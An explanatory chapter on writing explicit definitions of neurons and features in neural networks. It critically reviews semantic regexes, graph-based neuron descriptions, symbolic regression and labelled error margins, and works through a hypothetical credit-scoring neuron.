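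In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for concepts such as flattery and incorrect answers, then asked the model what each word meant. The model described the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers then put such descriptions into prompts to see whether they had the same effect as the new words. Some did, even though they seemed unrelated to the concept to a human reader. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms". They are close to the private code that Oikarinen and Weng warned about, since a definition could pass a test that uses only models and still mean something else to people.

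Some evidence from biology is more encouraging. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used ordinary language to describe neurons in V1 and V4, two visual areas of the macaque brain. It reports that, for most of the neurons, the descriptions were enough to generate new images with extreme predicted responses. However, the responses were predictions rather than new recordings, and the descriptions covered only the extremes, so they too may leave weaker responses undescribed. The descriptions also revealed no fundamentally new properties of these areas, and scientists may already have had the words they needed to describe them.

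Philosophers of interpretability disagree about how far human concepts can capture what a model represents. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes concepts that people can learn with effort or a good translation from "alien concepts", which they can't understand at all. It says the field rests on the conjecture that few or no concepts are both alien and vital to a model's behaviour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues instead that a language model may use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, and proposes identifying these distinctions before asking whether they can be translated. The disagreement is hard to settle by experiment, because when every attempt to describe a neuron fails, there may be no human concept that fits, or people may not have found the right description yet.

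## How can a definition be made explicit?

Many unclear definitions use concepts that people already have, so they need more exact wording rather than new words. A writer can use a small notation with fixed meanings, like the AND, OR and NOT of concept formulas but for text. A writer can also use a graph or an equation, which a computer can run to predict a neuron's activation without anyone interpreting a sentence. Another option is to keep a short label and give its error rate.

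### Semantic regexes

Programmers use regular expressions, or regexes, to describe patterns of characters, such as four digits followed by a hyphen. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, extended the idea from characters to meanings. They examined thousands of features on Neuronpedia by hand and added to the notation whenever they found a recurring pattern that it couldn't express. It has four main building blocks:

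| Block | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol (an exact string) | `[:symbol color:]` | "color" |
| Lexeme (the forms of a word) | `[:lexeme color:]` | "color", "colors", "coloring" |
| Field (a category or topic) | `[:field color:]` | "red", "blue" |
| Context (the subject of the text) | `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` | "blue" in "a blue state", but not in "blue skies" |

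Blocks written side by side must match one after the other. A vertical bar between two blocks means "or", and a question mark makes the block before it optional. For example, `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches both "a red rose" and "a daisy".

The pattern `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` means "a political title followed directly by a last name", as in "President Lincoln". The pattern `@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])` means "a length of time, in a text about prison sentences". It matches "30 years" in "sentenced to 30 years in prison", but not "four years" in "spent four years living in California".

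Patterns can still be ambiguous. The first one doesn't show whether the feature fires on the title, the name or both. Boggust and colleagues mention only the name when they put the pattern into words.

GPT-4o mini writes the patterns. It receives a short explanation of the notation, four worked examples, and ten top-activating passages with brackets marking the tokens where the feature's activation exceeds 30% of its maximum. Its instructions are to start with the marked text and use a symbol if the passages share an exact string, a lexeme if they share a word in different forms, and a field if they share a category. It should then add a context if all the passages have the same topic and the pattern doesn't already imply that topic. It should use the fewest blocks that describe the pattern precisely.

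Boggust and colleagues tested the patterns on 100 features per layer from each of three sparse autoencoders, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma 2 2B. They compared them with two kinds of free text by the same model, one written from marked passages and one from OpenAI's older lists of tokens and activations. These are some of the average scores for GPT-2 small:

| Measure | What it tests | Semantic regexes | Free text, marked passages | Free text, OpenAI's format |
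|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do texts written from the description activate the feature? | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Detection | Can a model use it to recognise activating passages? | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | Can a model use it to recognise activating tokens? | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Faithfulness | Does it fit what the network writes when the feature is stronger? | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

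Semantic regexes scored below free text from marked passages in 17 of 18 comparisons, across all six of the researchers' measures and all three sets of features. Most of the differences are modest, but the researchers' conclusion that semantic regexes perform on par with free text seems generous.

Part of the gap may arise because GPT-4o mini handles English well but had only a brief description of the notation. Boggust and colleagues report that it sometimes misinterpreted a block, both when writing patterns and when judging them. However, the gap hardly changed when they switched to the more capable GPT-4o.

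The patterns were shorter and much more consistent than free text. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 for free text from marked passages and 55 for OpenAI's format. When the researchers described the same features repeatedly from different samples of examples, the patterns were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 0% and 12.2% for the two kinds of free text. This test penalizes free text because it counts "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers" as different. But identical descriptions are useful to anyone searching thousands of features for duplicates.

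The researchers also tested the descriptions on 24 AI experts from their own organisation, who were asked to write three phrases that would activate each feature and one near miss that wouldn't. The score was the highest activation among the three phrases minus the activation on the near miss. Participants did at least as well with the patterns on 9 of 12 features. Only about six people saw each description. The researchers had also picked features for which both versions were accurate, so the study shows how well people understand correct descriptions but doesn't measure how often the descriptions are correct.

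One feature fires on times followed by "p.m.". Everyone who saw the pattern included "p.m." in their phrases, but one person who read the English description took it to mean any time in the evening. For a feature that fires on days of the week, the English description worked better. The pattern `[:field days of the week:]` led many participants to write a single word, such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English description mentioned "specific events", so participants wrote longer phrases, which activated the feature more strongly.

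Boggust and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Different valid patterns can describe the same feature, and some are hard to read, such as `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])`. The notation also doesn't specify whether "fruit" includes "Fruit". Short patterns can mislead readers, who would expect `[:field musician:]` to match "guitarist" when the feature fires on the names of famous musicians. The patterns for features with many unrelated triggers became long, incoherent lists.

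The notation also has no block for "unless" and no way to give the strength of a response, so it would be a poor fit for the credit neuron.

### A graph that makes predictions

Deciding what belongs to a field such as "flower" still takes judgement. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, avoid this by building definitions out of exact tokens. Their program starts from a neuron's top-activating passages and processes each one as follows:

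1. It finds the token with the highest activation and adds the preceding tokens back one at a time, until the activation reaches at least half of its value in the full passage. It discards everything earlier.
2. It replaces each remaining token in turn with a blank. The token's importance is 1 − (activation with the blank / activation without it).
3. A small language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for the important tokens. The program keeps those that preserve at least half of the activation.
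4. It adds the results to a graph in which each path leads from a triggering token back through the context it needs. Unimportant tokens become slots that any token can fill, and the end of each path stores an activation.

The importance in step 2 is a relative version of the removal impact from the first section. Suppose a neuron activates at 8 on "except" in "everyone except", and replacing "everyone" with a blank lowers its activation to 2. The importance of "everyone" is then 1 − 2/8, or 0.75.

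To predict activations on a new text, the program looks up each token in the graph and checks whether the tokens before it match one of the paths. The prediction is the highest activation stored on a matching path, or 0 if no path matches.

Foote and colleagues built graphs for every neuron in a six-layer language model with 3,072 neurons per layer, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. They used ten top-activating passages per neuron to build the graph and ten others to test it. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded half its maximum. For comparison, they tried a plain list of triggering tokens and a list that also required the five preceding tokens to match.

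| Layer | Graph: precision | Graph: recall | Graph: F1 | Token list: F1 | Five-token context: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| Sixth | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The graphs beat both lists in every layer, but in the last layer most of their predicted firings were wrong. The graphs would probably do worse on ordinary text, where a triggering token is more likely to appear in the wrong context. The model was also favourable to the graphs, because its activation function encourages each neuron to have a single meaning.

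A graph covers only the words in the examples used to build it. This is a bigger limitation in later layers, where neurons respond less to particular words. Foote and colleagues suggest matching tokens by meaning instead. That would cover more words, but someone would have to decide how similar two words must be to count as a match.

The graphs make some kinds of polysemanticity easy to see. One neuron's graph has three disconnected parts, one each for a Dutch, an English and a Swedish phrase. A program can also compare graphs, and this comparison revealed 60 pairs of neurons with very similar behaviour.

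### An equation for a neuron

When the inputs are named numbers, as in the bank's data, an equation is the obvious form for a definition. But the full formula for a neuron deep inside a network may involve thousands of weights. Symbolic regression searches for a short equation that behaves similarly. It generates many small formulas from variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication, then repeatedly modifies the ones that fit best.

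Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Regression Gradients*, fits the formula to a neuron's gradients instead of its activations. The reason is that a network may compute a simple quantity g and then distort it with some function φ that nobody can read:

f(x) = φ(g(x)), and therefore ∇f(x) = φ′(g(x)) × ∇g(x)

Here f is the neuron's output and ∇f is the list of its slopes with respect to each input. At any point, the distortion multiplies all the slopes by the same number, φ′, so their proportions stay the same. The program removes the distortion by scaling the neuron's slopes and the candidate formula's to the same overall length before comparing them.

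Wherever the credit neuron fires, its slopes are 1.2, 0.9, −0.8 and −0.1. The method could therefore return 12U + 9M − 8T − I, which has the right proportions. But it couldn't find the threshold, because adding a constant to a formula doesn't change its slopes. Wetzel considers this a minor problem, since one can fit a single number afterwards. But a loan officer would need that number to tell whether the neuron fires for a particular applicant.

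Wetzel tested the method on six artificial datasets with two to six inputs. In each, a known formula divided the data into two classes, and a network learned to tell them apart. By Wetzel's count, the method recovered the exact form of the formula from the network's output neuron in four cases and a good approximation in two.

One of the approximations puts every case in the right class if the threshold is set at 0. The correct rule used x₁x₂/D, where D is a sum of squares, and set the boundary between the classes at 1. The method instead returned x₁x₂ − D, which is above 0 exactly when x₁x₂/D is above 1. This formula would be a correct strict definition but would give the wrong strengths.

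The program returns a range of formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and a person still has to choose one. Wetzel notes that the best choice is often the formula where accuracy improves most sharply, but in one of the six tests it wasn't. Wetzel also argues that the method works for hidden neurons, but tested it only on output neurons. None of the tests had as many inputs as there are pixels in an image or numbers inside a language model.

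### What a stated error rate means

Some short labels are too useful to replace with a formula. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) keep the label and attach an error margin, the percentage of images without the labelled concept that still activate the neuron. They calculate it at several activation thresholds. The neuron labelled "buffet" activates on 32.7% of images without a buffet, but exceeds 20% of its maximum activation on only 12.4% of them and 60% on 0.8%.

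Dalal and colleagues take the 12.4% to mean that when the neuron exceeds the 20% threshold, its detection of a buffet is wrong at most about 12.4% of the time. This doesn't follow, because the share of wrong detections also depends on how common buffets are. The next table is based on the generous assumption that the neuron exceeds the threshold on every image with a buffet.

| Images with a buffet | Correct detections per 10,000 images | False alarms | Share of detections that are wrong |
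|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 619 | 11% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,114 | 53% |
| 1% | 100 | 1,225 | 92% |

So the claim is about right if half the images show buffets, and badly wrong if few do. A reader who sees "buffet, error margin 12.4%" would probably make the same mistake as the researchers.

The margin also changes with the dataset. Dalal and colleagues calculated it on images from Google and checked it on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes. For "building and dome", the margin at the 20% threshold fell from 45.1% to 5.9%, but for "buffet" it rose from 12.4% to 25.8%. They conclude that the original margins generally hold or improve. But their overall test included only labels that had already done well in individual tests, which made a favourable result almost certain.

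Even the term "error margin" is ambiguous. In their later tutorial, Dalal and colleagues define it as the difference between how often a neuron fires on images with the concept and how often it fires on images without it, so a large margin is good, whereas in the earlier paper it was bad. For the "fence" neuron, the margin would be 77.9% by the earlier definition and about 21 percentage points by the later one.

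A stated error rate is therefore informative only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of, which threshold and images it applies to, and how common the concept is in the images at hand. The reader can then tell when a single neuron isn't enough to identify a concept. One "skyscraper" neuron exceeds the 20% threshold on 26.9% of images without skyscrapers, but that neuron and two others all exceed it on only 3.0% of them, so "skyscraper" is a more dependable label for the three together than for that one.

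### The credit neuron in three versions

We can now write the credit neuron's definition at three levels of detail.

- **Short label:** Credit strain.
- **Sentence:** Using more of the credit limit and missing more payments raise the activation, and a longer credit history lowers it; these effects add up, so a large one can make up for another, and income hardly matters.
- **Exact rule:** The activation is 1.2U + 0.9M − 0.8T − 0.1I − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative.

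A reader would predict the following for the three applicants from earlier sections:

| Version | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short label | Fires | Unclear: heavy credit use, but an average payment record | Unclear: many missed payments, but ordinary credit use |
| Sentence | Fires strongly: all three main inputs raise it | Probably fires: very heavy credit use against a fairly long history | Probably fires: missed payments and a short history make up for ordinary credit use |
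| Exact rule | 2.58 | 1.7 | 2.29 |

The sentence gives the right impression in all three cases, and a careful reader might guess that B has the lowest activation. It is less helpful for the applicant with U = 1, M = 0.5 and T = 2, whose long history keeps the neuron off. The reader knows that two inputs raise the activation and one lowers it, but not whether the total increase is larger than the decrease.

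Stating the threshold in words would make the definition more explicit. If the other inputs are average, the neuron starts to fire when credit use is about 0.4 standard deviations above average, missed payments about 0.6 above, or credit history about 0.6 below. Income would have to be five standard deviations below average, which makes "hardly matters" precise.

### What to state

These examples suggest that an explicit definition should cover seven items. The percentages for the credit neuron are calculated assuming, as before, that the inputs are independent and normally distributed.

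| Item | Entry for the credit neuron |
|---|---|
| Inputs and direction | Credit use and missed payments raise the activation; a longer history lowers it, and higher income lowers it slightly |
| How they combine | Their weighted values add up |
| Threshold | The neuron fires when the weighted sum exceeds 0.5 |
| Range of activation | 0 for about 62% of applicants and above 2.3 for the top 5% |
| Data examined | The formula itself, not a sample of applicants |
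| Cause or effect | What activates the neuron; its effect on the credit score is unknown |
| Known exceptions | None for the exact rule; the short label leaves out applicants such as C |

Most neurons have no known formula this simple, so for them the entry on the data matters much more. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) argues that a reading of a neuron counts as a measurement only if it comes with the range of inputs it covers, its unit, and the checks that rule out an artefact of the method. Comparisons between stages of training should also include the smallest change that the method can detect.

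Wilam applies this to a language model for computer code. To test whether a neuron responds to "for" loops in Python, the method takes the neuron's average activation on the word "for" at the start of such loops and subtracts its average on the same word elsewhere, such as in a comment. It then divides the difference by how much the neuron's activation normally varies on ordinary code, because a raw difference of 0.5 might be large for one neuron and negligible for another. A result of 2 means that the average activation on "for" is higher at the start of loops than elsewhere by twice this normal variation.

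The method then repeats the calculation with newly drawn surroundings for the loops to show how much the result depends on the particular prompts. But half of the prompts have 55 tokens or fewer, so a careful definition would include the caveat that it may not hold in long files. Someone also has to name the concept first, so the method can make "responds to 'for' loops" precise but can't be used to discover that the neuron responds to them.

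### Who needs how much?

Precise definitions are usually longer. The table of seven items uses over 80 words to describe a neuron with four inputs, and a language model's neurons can be far more complicated. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o split its drafts for one neuron into separate conditions, and at least a dozen of these were about computer code. One is 46 words long, and two others differ only in whether a comment is "in-line". Few people would read such a list for one neuron, and even fewer would read one for each of the hundreds of neurons in an attribution graph.

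Extra words can also make a definition less clear. In the semantic regex study, one feature fires on forms of the phrase "expected to". Its English description added that the phrase often indicates anticipation, which was true of the typical examples but irrelevant to whether the feature fires. Because of this detail, one participant assumed that a sentence about the phrase's meaning wouldn't activate the feature, but the sentence activated it strongly.

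A short formula may not be easy to understand either. Wetzel points out that the most compact form of the central equation of particle physics fits on a coffee mug, but means nothing to people who don't know the theory. An engineer can easily understand the credit neuron's rule, but a loan officer may not know what a standardised credit history of −0.5 means.

It therefore makes sense to write several versions for different readers. Someone looking for a particular neuron among thousands needs the label, and a loan officer probably needs the sentence. An auditor checking the bank's claims needs the exact rule and the data behind it. The main risk is that people copy the label into a report or diagram without the rest, so it is worth linking the label to the full definition.

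For the few neurons that justify the work, it seems best to write the most exact definition first and then shorten it, testing each shorter version on cases such as B and C. Nobody could start from "credit strain" and work out that a long credit history lowers the activation.
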